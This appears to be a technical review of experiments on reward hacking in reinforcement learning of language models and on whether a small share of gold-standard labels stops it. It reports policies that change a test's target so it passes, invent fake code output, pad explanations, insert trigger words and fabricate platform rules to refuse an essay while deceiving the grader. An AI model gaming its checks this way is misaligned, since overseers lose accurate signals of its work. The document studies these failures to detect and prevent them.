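# Testing whether a few gold labels stop a policy from exploiting its reward model

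## What these experiments ask and how they are built

Developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to improve language models. The model produces answers, an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The check is usually cheaper and cruder than the human judgement it replaces, so the model can learn to give wrong answers that score well, which researchers call reward hacking. One proposed remedy is to have a more trustworthy evaluator judge a small share of the answers during training, and several recent experiments test whether this works.

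*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns an arithmetic game into a programming task in which reward hacking is easy to see. The model receives four numbers and a target in one file and a test program in another. It has to write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target, and it returns edited versions of both files. It earns its reward if the test passes. Given 6, 83, 96 and 10 with a target of 57, a model with three billion parameters worked through three sums, got 29, 163 and 175, and then changed the target in the file to 175, so the test passed. It could have solved the problem honestly with 83 − 96/6 − 10 = 57. By the end of training, the same model was cheating on about 60 per cent of problems, every time by changing the target.

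An expert would reject this answer in seconds, but a run of that size produces about 160,000 answers (4,000 problems, eight answers to each, five passes through the set), and nobody pays an expert to read them all. If the expert checked one answer in twenty, would training still drift toward the altered target?

A model might keep cheating even when an expert checks some of its answers. Suppose a passed test earns 1, a failed test earns 0, and the expert can only set the reward of a caught cheat to 0. If the expert catches 5% of cheats, cheating earns 0.95 on average, while not cheating earns 0 on a problem the model cannot solve honestly. Whether the checks stop the cheating therefore depends on how many there are, what each one does to training, and which answers are checked.

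### Terms

The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. If the prompt asks it to make 57, for example, it might assign 2 per cent to the honest expression above and 10 per cent to the altered target. The *reward* is the number that training assigns to an answer, such as 1 for passing a test.

The *judge* is the easy-to-run program or model that computes that reward for every training output. It can be a test program, a language model instructed to grade, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Papers also call it the proxy or the weak verifier. The *gold standard* is a more trusted evaluator whose verdict the experimenter treats as the truth. In Countdown-Code, it is a few lines of code that compare the expression with the original numbers and target.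 An *exploit* is an output that the judge accepts and the gold standard rejects, and the *exploit rate* is the share of all sampled outputs that are exploits.

Khalifa and colleagues trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), as most recent experiments of this sort do. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus that average. If four answers have rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the two passing answers have an advantage of +0.5 and the other two −0.5. If one of the passing answers is honest and the other has an altered target, training reinforces both equally. The strength of the reinforcement also depends on the rest of the group. An exploit that is the only pass among four answers has an advantage of 0.75, while an exploit that is one of three passes has 0.25.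 Many implementations divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which makes these advantages 1.5 and 0.5.

*KL divergence* measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the trained policy's answers. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of 0. A policy that produced some exploit once in a hundred answers at the start and now produces nothing else has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

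### The scaling laws of 2022

Researchers put a model in the expert's place because human comparisons are expensive. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains against the reward model. Checking whether the policy is really improving would require new human comparisons at every stage of training, and many of them each time, because the differences are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with six billion parameters as the gold standard, treating its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Then they optimized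 a policy against each smaller model and recorded the gold scores of the results.

They optimized against the judge's score in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and only the answer the judge scores highest is kept. The policy's weights stay fixed, but the selection amounts to a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the original policy. In RL, the weights change step by step. With both methods, the judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. This later stage is called *overoptimization*.

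Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence, on the ground that KL behaves like a squared distance. They set R to 0 at the starting policy and fitted one curve for each method:

- best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes how fast the gold score climbs at first and β how strongly overoptimization lowers it. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n curve peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to its starting value of 0 at d = 10. These values only illustrate the shape. The largest best-of-n experiment, with n = 60,000, reached about 10 nats, or d ≈ 3.2, and reaching d = 5 would take some 200 billion answers per prompt. For the RL curve, α = 1 and β = 0.5 give a peak of about 1.4 near d = 2.7 and a return to 0 near d = 7.4. Gao and colleagues note that the RL formula cannot be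 right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

They chose both formulas after trying several, which risks picking one that fits only by chance. But the best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. In RL, a larger judge gave a smaller β and nearly the same α, so a better judge mostly delayed the decline. A larger policy did not overoptimize sooner, though they compared only two sizes. A KL penalty, the usual way to limit overoptimization, had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

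The hump seems to hold more generally than either formula. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate judge. With GPT-4's verdicts replacing the gold score, Gao's RL formula fitted their summarization results well, but a plain quadratic in d fitted about as well. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with current models, using gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, as the gold standard and Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. When the judges scored answers immediately, the judge's score rose while the gold score fell, as in the earlier work. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the gold score rose too, but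 the policies had found a kind of answer that also deceived gpt-oss-120b.

The latest revision accounts for the number of labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the judge and K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. Even when log M is the smaller term, extra ordinary labels help little, because √log M grows by only 40 per cent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range of the experiments. The measurements, which use a 70-billion-parameter gold standard, agree with the formula, although log M without the square root fits almost as well for the smallest judge. The experiments cover best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates RL, but no policy trained with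 RL. The theory also assumes that the comparisons are chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and the paper leaves adaptively collected labels to future work.

### Releasing gold labels during training

The newer experiments study adaptive labels. In the designs of Gao and of Liu, the gold standard labels data for the judge before training and scores the policy for the experimenter, but nothing it produces during RL reaches the policy. Gao and colleagues calculated, but did not test, that retraining the judge on fresh labels in k rounds during RL should raise the final gold score by β · d · log k, provided that α and β stay the same from round to round.

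The newer experiments keep the 2022 design, except that a few of the gold standard's verdicts now also affect the policy's updates during RL. A verdict on one output is a *gold label*, and revealing it to the training process is a *gold check*, or an audit in many papers. The *label budget* is the share of outputs that get a gold label, counted either among all outputs or only among those the judge accepts. If a training step produces 256 answers and the judge accepts half of them, 5 per cent of all answers is about 13 labels, while 5 per cent of accepted answers is about 6.

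The case for labels at this point in training comes from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026). RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the judge is an automatic check such as a test suite. The paper proves that the judge's verdicts, however many are collected, are not enough in general to identify which accepted answers are wrong, so that information has to come from another source.

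The gold standard serves two purposes in the same run, and the results can be interpreted only if the two are kept separate. It supplies a limited number of labels for training, and it measures the outcome with unlimited labels that are hidden from training. Khalifa and colleagues used it only for measurement, and they watched the true reward diverge from the test result. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for both. Each step of the paper's Countdown-Code experiment produces 256 answers, and the gold standard labels every one of them "for measurement only". Training receives labels for an expected 28 per cent of the answers that the judge accepted, which would be about 36 labels if it accepted half. Rejected answers need no check in this design, because the gold standard never passes an answer that the judge has rejected. The experimenters can therefore classify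 every answer as correct, an exploit or a failure, but training receives only the gold labels that its budget allows.

The experiments measure the exploit rate with a full set of hidden verdicts rather than with the labels that training uses. At 5 per cent, those labels are too few to track the exploit rate from step to step. They may also be unrepresentative, since a rule that sends suspicious answers to be checked will find more exploits than an average sample contains. No human expert could supply the full set. A developer with a real expert and a real budget would have verdicts only on the few answers the expert had read, and would have to guess about the rest.

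Hidden labels can still influence training indirectly. An experimenter who uses the hidden gold score to pick the best stopping point has used labels that the budget does not count. In one control run, Li and colleagues used 5,250 gold labels from a separate sample to decide how often to check different groups of answers, while the run's own training budget was 1,498. They report the 5,250 labels but leave them out of the budget, which is reasonable in a control. A developer copying the method with human experts would have to pay for those labels too.

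### The order of work

1. Choose the gold standard and the judge. They have to disagree about some answers that the policy can actually reach, and the gold standard has to be cheap enough to run on everything. Khalifa and colleagues point out that ordinary mathematics problems fail the first condition, because matching the known answer almost is the task. Large agentic coding environments fail the second, because deciding whether the work is really done takes expensive judgement.

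2. Fix the measures and the comparison runs before training starts. A run without any gold labels and a run with a label on every accepted answer are the natural reference points for partial checking. Li and colleagues committed themselves to the runs, the main measure and the decision rule of each comparison in advance.

3. Choose how a gold label enters training. It can replace the reward of the answer it belongs to. It can correct the judge's scores so that they are right on average, as the doubly robust reward does. Moya and colleagues use it to alter the direction of the policy's update, and it can also go into retraining the judge.

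4. Choose which outputs get the labels. The simplest rule is to draw them at random. Other rules look for the answers where a label is likely to change the most, and what counts as such an answer depends in part on what happens to a caught exploit, so it makes sense to settle this after step 3.

5. Interpret the result. If the exploit rate stops growing, then so many correct labels, delivered instantly, were enough for this policy against this judge. A human expert is slower and sometimes wrong, and the policy may learn to produce the very answers that the expert gets wrong. Carrying the result over to that expert takes a further argument, which the run itself does not supply.

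## Choosing a gold standard and a judge that can be exploited

An experiment can detect only the exploits that its gold standard rejects. If the policy learns to give wrong answers that both the judge and the gold standard accept, the hidden gold score rises and the run looks like a success. The judge also has to accept some wrong answers that the policy can learn to produce, because otherwise there is no exploitation for the gold labels to prevent.

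### Three kinds of gold standard

A large language model or reward model can grade nearly anything, including essays and advice that no program can check. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as their gold standard. They had it score answers from 0 to 9 and fine-tuned their Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores. They avoided a Qwen3 gold standard because the judges were from the same family. They then trained three small policies for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b score each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

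Among the judges that scored immediately, the larger ones delayed the fall in the gold score and raised its peak, but none prevented the fall. With judges that reasoned first, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, so Liu and colleagues read the answers. One policy, asked for a 350-word essay on habits worth changing, refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade it to write text. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a rule that banned this exact essay. gpt-oss-120b rated such answers highly. The policy did this consistently in the 100 outputs they inspected. Their grading instructions already warned against such tricks, and rewriting the instructions several times did not help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90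 per cent of the time.

Someone who looked only at the gold curve would have concluded from this experiment that reasoning judges prevent overoptimization. Anyone who uses a language model as the gold standard therefore needs to read some of the trained policy's answers, especially after the gold score rises suddenly.

Mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with full test suites allow an exact verifier, a program that costs almost nothing to run on every output. Flattery does not affect its results, but it still makes mistakes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) compared their verifier with a blind reading of 200 answers by hand and found five disagreements, all over correct answers that the policy had not put in the box that the program reads. Test suites can make the more harmful mistake of passing wrong code. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get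 Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) cite an audit in which 28.5 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, accepted an incorrect patch. A verifier that checks only the final answer also passes correct answers that rest on bad reasoning.

Arunkumar and colleagues built an oracle that also checks the reasons. Their tasks come from access control, where a set of rules (a gate) allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role, the tool and the target domain. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute the gate's decision for each one. It then uses these decisions to find every *minimal sufficient reason*, a smallest set of features whose values force the decision regardless of the other features. The policy must cite the features that explain a decision, and the oracle compares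 them with these reasons.

The true score is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Precision P is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall R is the share of a minimal reason's features that the explanation cites, calculated for the reason it covers best. Suppose a gate blocks a request because the user is a guest and the target domain is external, and no other reason would suffice. An explanation that cites only these two features scores 1. Citing six more features lowers precision to 0.25 and leaves recall at 1, so the score drops to 0.4. A judge that only checks whether the cited features suffice to force the decision gives both explanations full marks.

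In the oracle study, a policy with four billion parameters learned to exploit this judge. Its true score on 96 unseen cases started at 0.731 and fell to 0.667 in one run and 0.639 in another, while two runs trained on the exact score reached 0.838 and 0.905. In the run that ended at 0.667, the judge's score on the unseen cases was 0.940. The policy learned to cite more features, with the average rising from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, although its explanations became shorter. A gold standard that checked only the decision could not have detected this, because padding an explanation with extra features leaves the decision unchanged.

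Such an oracle exists only where a program can work out the whole decision rule. It also compares the stated reasons with the gate, which does not show whether the policy used those reasons. An exact answer verifier, like the one in Countdown-Code, is the easier choice for a first test of gold labels.

### Why the judge's errors have to be repeatable

Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and, at random, 20 per cent of the wrong ones. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0.2 on average. Training still favours correct answers, and no kind of wrong answer gets a higher average reward than another, so the policy has no exploit to learn. If the judge instead accepts every answer that contains the word "python", a wrong answer with that word gets a reward of 1 every time, and training makes the word more common.

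In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They built one error pattern at a time into an exact verifier and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps. With the verifier intact, both models improved from about 20 to about 90 per cent correct.

| Error built into the judge | Effect on true accuracy |
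|---|---|
| Random acceptance of wrong answers or rejection of correct ones, at rates of 20 to 50 per cent | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | A longer delay, then learning |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the true value | Levels off too low |
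| Accepts only near misses on one side of the true value | Worse than with near misses on both sides, up to collapse |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

The wrongful rejections mostly caused delays, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever triggered them. When the judge rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo confused the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

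The wrongful acceptances did lasting harm, and the amount depended on what else the policy wrote with the trigger. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of a mostly correct calculation, while one rewarded for "python" wrote code and then invented its output, giving −33.054 for the sum above, which is 79.637. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage, computed from the true rewards, of the answers that contain the trigger. It is positive if those answers are right more often than the rest. In tests with three-token triggers, common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common triggers with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative one tended to die out.

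The judge's overall error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. A judge that accepts near misses on only one side of the true value accepts fewer wrong answers than one that accepts them on both sides, but it led to a worse outcome, probably because the reward kept pushing the policy to overestimate or underestimate. A judge that accepted very few wrong answers at the start could still cause total collapse. The initial rate describes the answers the untrained policy gives, and training changes those answers. When the judge accepted near misses on both sides, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100 per cent within about 50 steps.

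Egashira and colleagues also tried simple gold checking, replacing the flawed judge with the exact verifier on some steps. Using the verifier on one step in ten, which puts a gold label on 10 per cent of all answers, mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off. With the judge that caused collapse, the same 10 per cent only slowed the collapse a little, and preventing it required the verifier on every second step. The same share of gold labels may therefore work with one judge and fail with another, even on the same task. In most of these runs the trigger also survived. The policy combined it with correct reasoning, so the flawed judge accepted everything and only the steps with gold labels provided a training signal.

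Random errors can also do harm. Arunkumar and colleagues trained for only 150 steps, and random noise still made their results considerably worse. Before training, they measured each judge's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations with different true scores, counting a tie as half an error. Where the table gives two true scores, they come from two runs. Every run started at a true score of 0.731.

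| What the judge gets wrong | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Merges some features into one | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Misreads 5 per cent of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15 per cent of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Misreads 30 per cent of features at random | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Ignores precision, rewards recall | 0.132 | 0.692 |
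| Ignores precision, rewards sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Ignores the reasons, rewards the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

With ten features, misreading each one 15 per cent of the time distorts about 80 per cent of explanations. This noise lowered the true score, but the policy did not learn to exploit it, and the noisy judge's own score fell even further. With the two judges that reward recall or sufficiency, the policy learned to pad its explanations. These judges are also *optimistic*, meaning that they score explanations above their true value on average. In these runs, optimistic judges did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same selection error, after allowing for steps on which training had no effect.

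The sufficiency judge did less damage in a second implementation. It lowered the true score by between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten runs, compared with 0.22 in the original, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference. Anyone who reuses their judge should first check that it still lowers the true score in their own setup.

The judge that checks only the decision is a poor choice for a different reason. It soon gave every explanation full marks, so all advantages were zero and the policy learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps. If gold labels were added to such a run, the policy could learn only from them. A higher true score would then show that the policy can learn from correct labels, but not whether those labels can stop an exploit.

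### How accurate the judge should be

The judge has to be good enough that training on it first improves the policy, and bad enough that further training eventually makes it worse. Wang, Liu and Blanchet aimed for this middle range in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Their main judge agreed with the gold standard, a larger reward model, on 85.7 per cent of answer pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They describe a judge with 73.6 per cent agreement as a stress test and one with 95.2 per cent as a sanity check.

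Under the 85.7 per cent judge, ordinary GRPO's gold score peaked at 1.27 above its starting value. The judge's score had risen by 2.80 at that point, though the two models' scales may differ. Peak gold gains across the nine training methods compared ranged from 0.79 to 1.43, so differences between methods could still appear with this judge. If the judge were nearly perfect, a run without gold labels might contain so few exploits that it ended up much like a run with them. The gold score might never rise under a judge close to guessing, leaving no gain for exploitation to undo.

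Agreement is only a rough guide, because it depends on which answers the experimenter measures it on. Lyu and colleagues compared two mathematics judges, one fine-tuned from the other. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate (0.979 against 0.933), but it accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the original. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. In the gpt-oss-120b experiments, a judge that graded immediately using a rubric had an agreement score of 89.7 (on a scale where 100 is perfect), but the gold score of its policies still fell. A smaller judge that reasoned first scored 85.9, and its policy learned to deceive the gold standard.

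Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, report a finding that seems to contradict this. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using 12 language models as judges. Each judge used a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and decided which criteria an answer met. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then scored the trained policies.

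On hard medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.16 before training. Training with either of two open-weight judges, Gemma 4 31B or Gemma 4 26B, raised its score to 0.34, the best result with any judge, although these two agreed with the expensive models on 85 and 79 per cent of criteria, respectively. Grading 1,000 tasks cost an estimated 45 cents with Gemma 4 26B and 133 dollars with Claude Opus 4.6.

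Some cheap judges harmed training. LFM2 24B agreed with the expensive models on only 52 per cent of criteria. With it as the judge, the largest policy's score still rose to 0.21, but the smallest policy's score fell from 0.08 to 0.03 and its answers shrank to about one token. Qwen3 8B agreed on 77 per cent of criteria, nearly as many as the smaller Gemma, but the largest policy ended at 0.08 under it, which Plesner and colleagues could not explain.

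Their result and the exploitation results can both be right, because they address different questions. Plesner and colleagues asked whether a cheap judge produces as good a policy as a more expensive one. They trained no policy on the verdicts of the three expensive models and ran no dedicated test for reward hacking. A policy can finish above its starting score and still be past its peak. On the legal and financial tasks, answers grew from around 2,000 tokens to nearly the limit of 5,000 under every judge. The study doesn't establish whether the extra length was useful or only raised the judges' scores. If the expensive models also favor long answers, their scores can't settle this.

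The set-up also made exploitation harder. Tasks had 11 to 18 criteria on average, so a mistake on one usually moved the reward only a little. Training lasted about 50 or 100 steps, whereas the deceptive refusals took at least 700 to become common. The short runs are probably not the whole explanation, since padding appeared within 150 steps on the access-control tasks.

A cheap judge should therefore be good enough if it ranks the answers to a given prompt mostly in the right order and the policy seldom produces the answers it overrates. One such judge in the access-control study was Claude Haiku, a language model that read the explanations in place of an exact program and had a selection error of 0.090. The policy trained on its scores reached 0.865, about the same as the 0.871 average from training on the exact score. Exploitation becomes likely when the policy already produces overrated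 answers often enough for training to reinforce them, and an experimenter can measure how often it does so before training.

### Getting an exploit to appear

A judge may have a serious flaw that the policy never finds. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns that can fool mathematics judges, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of these on its own in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. When they trained it for 300 steps without further preparation, it did not exploit the judge.

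They therefore planted the patterns, a step they call seeding. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of these with the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples, and they rotated these percentages over three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared at each percentage. The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, three of them without seeding. An exact verifier scored the policy's answers to 100 separate problems every ten steps, but its scores never affected the reward. A pattern counted as exploited once its exploits had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

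Before each run, Lyu and colleagues calculated every pattern's *exposure*:

exposure = N × p × f

Here N is the number of answers per training step (256), p is the share of the starting policy's answers that consist of the pattern, and f is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. If the policy writes "{" in 4 per cent of its answers and the judge accepts it on 63 per cent of problems, the exposure is about 6.5 rewarded exploits per step. If the policy writes it in only 0.3 per cent of its answers, the exposure is about 0.5. Measuring p took 4,000 sampled answers, about 5 per cent of what one training run produces.

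The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. Ranking patterns by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified the right one in 6 of these runs, and ranking them by the policy's own frequency alone would have done so in 2. The policy exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92. This threshold came from the runs with four of the judges, and it correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in 8 of the 9 runs with the other three. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. The acceptance rate distinguished exploited patterns from unexploited ones nearly as well as exposure did. Knowing how often the policy produces each pattern helped most in predicting which one it would exploit first.

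All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about 20 per cent of answers to hard problems and about 65 per cent of answers to easy ones, so an accepted answer had an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. The mix of sources also differed between hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Still, hard prompts are the better choice for an experiment that needs an exploit.

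To become an exploit, a pattern also has to be accepted by the judge more often than the policy's average answer. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule blocking one pattern, and exposure predicted the next exploit in three of them. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30 per cent of the time, barely above its overall rate of 26 per cent, and the pattern never became common. Blocking the first pattern the policy had exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before the policy exploited another. Gold labels that suppress one exploit might similarly shift the policy to another, so it makes sense to track the exploit rate across all patterns together.

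Even without a block, the first exploit did not always last. Once most of the answers to a prompt use it, it is the average answer, and a pattern the judge accepts more often can displace it. Such a displacement happened in several runs, once only 10 steps after the first exploit set in. Exposure does not predict these later changes because it describes only the starting policy.

Seeding makes the test less realistic. In the main runs, the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would probably let through by accident. Six further runs used only two patterns, at 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples in total, and exposure again determined which exploit came first in every run. Khalifa and colleagues saw cheating return during RL after about 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples had contained it, so the smaller doses are plausible. But no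 seeded run can show how often a policy would discover the exploit unaided, and all of these runs used one small policy and patterns known in advance.

Seeded exploits may also make gold labels look more effective than they are. Every "{" is the same answer, so penalizing one makes them all less likely. The made-up rules in the deceptive refusals differed from prompt to prompt, so a label on one refusal might do less to discourage the next.

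An experimenter can also produce an exploit by building a flaw into the judge. Lyu and colleagues used a judge that accepted every answer without a box around it, and exploitation began at step 150, after the policy had collected about 300 rewards for such answers. A run like this is a positive control, which confirms that the training set-up can produce exploitation and that the measurements detect it. Without one, an experimenter who sees no exploits in a run with gold labels cannot tell whether the labels prevented them or none would have occurred anyway. The judges that accept "python" or ignore precision also have deliberate flaws. These flaws are simpler than those of most real judges, so the number of labels that stops an engineered exploit may be too small to stop a natural one.

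An experimenter can also train without gold labels until the policy exploits the judge, save that checkpoint, and start every comparison run from it. No run then depends on whether the policy happens to find the exploit. The experiment now tests whether gold labels can remove exploitation the policy has already learned, which may be harder or easier than preventing it. Suppose random checks cover 5 per cent of 256 answers per step. If 2 per cent of the answers are exploits, the checks catch about one exploit every four steps. If half of the answers are exploits at the checkpoint, the checks catch about six per step, but there is also far more exploitation to undo. The checkpoint should not come too late. Once nearly every answer to a prompt is an exploit the judge accepts, the judge's rewards are all equal and the policy can learn only from the gold labels, as with the judge that looked only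 at decisions.

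## Choosing the measures and the comparison runs

Gold labels may reduce one sign of exploitation but not another, or may reduce those signs only because the policy has stopped learning. An experimenter therefore needs several measures and several comparison runs that start from the same policy.

### The gap between judge and gold

The most direct measure is the average judge score minus the average gold score on the same outputs. If both evaluators simply accept or reject, it breaks down as follows:

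J − G = exploit rate − wrongful rejection rate

J and G are the shares of outputs that the judge and the gold standard accept. The gap, J − G, equals the exploit rate (the share that the judge accepts and the gold standard rejects) minus the wrongful rejection rate (the share that the judge rejects and the gold standard accepts). If both rates are 15 per cent, the gap is zero despite the exploits. The change in the gap during training is usually more informative than its size.

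In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this change for agents that operate a computer from screenshots. They trained an eight-billion-parameter policy for 75 steps on tasks in a web browser, a presentation program and an operating system. Three model-based judges supplied the reward in turn. The gold standard was the fixed rules that OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, uses to decide whether a task is done. For each judge they calculated ΔJ − ΔG, the part of the rise in the judge's pass rate that the gold standard does not confirm. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over the three kinds of task.

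| Judge | Rise in J | Rise in G | Unconfirmed rise | Gap at start | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge looked strict before training, when it accepted fewer outputs than the rules did, yet it allowed by far the most exploitation. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, but its policy also improved little. The unconfirmed part made up 31 per cent of the judge's own rise for SeekJudge, 83 per cent for CUAJudge and 37 per cent for OS-Themis. The difference between 4.2 and 2.9 points is too small to rank two judges, because training success had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points across repeated runs.

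Some of the unconfirmed rise may also be real progress that the rules missed. On a different benchmark, a judge built on the coding agent Codex disagreed with the rules on 71 of roughly 1,000 recorded attempts. A human who did not know which verdict came from the judge agreed with it in 48 of those 71 cases.

Comparing runs at the same training step can mislead if gold labels slow the policy's movement away from its starting point. On the illustrative RL curve from the first section, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a run without gold labels might after 100 steps have reached d = 5 (a KL divergence of 25 nats), where the gold score is 0.98. A run with gold labels might have reached only d = 1.5 (2.25 nats), where the gold score is 1.20. The labelled run looks better, but both points lie on the same curve, so stopping the other run early would have worked just as well, and the two runs would have had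 the same gold score at equal KL divergence.

KL divergence also has flaws as a measure. It adds up over the tokens of an answer, so longer answers tend to raise it, and harmless changes of style raise it as well as exploits. It makes sense to plot the gold score against both training steps and KL divergence. The plot against steps shows what a given amount of training produces, and the plot against KL divergence shows whether the labels changed the direction of training or only its speed.

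### Exploits and newly rewarded errors

The exploit rate counts only wrongful acceptances, so wrongful rejections can't cancel them out. Li and colleagues report its average over all 40 training steps and over the last ten, because a policy can exploit the reward model heavily at first and then recover.

The exploit rate misses attempts that happen to be harmless. One programming environment, which Li and colleagues also used, is built on problems from the website LeetCode. The policy there can define its own test function, which the judge then runs. If the program also passes the real tests, the gold standard counts the answer as correct. In runs where 36 to 52 per cent of late answers were exploits, 84 to 95 per cent of late answers contained such a function. The same behaviour would have produced more exploits on harder problems.

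In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) make such a habit easy to count with a test environment called CHERRL. The judge's score is a clean score from a language model plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The average gap between the judge's score and the clean score is therefore half the share of answers with the feature, so a gap of 0.25 means that half of the answers have it. The researchers also measure how common the feature is among high-scoring answers. This second figure describes the answers that training is likely to reinforce, but it is not an exploit rate, because it includes excellent answers that also praise themselves.

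A rubric judge allows a finer measure, one criterion at a time. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the judge's verdicts every 25 steps on the same 300 test prompts. They picked out the criteria that the judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint, and had a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) decide on them too:

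rejected share = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

The rejected share is 65 per cent if the judge newly credits 40 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 26 of them. Before training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92 per cent in both fields. Under the weaker judge, the rejected share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science.

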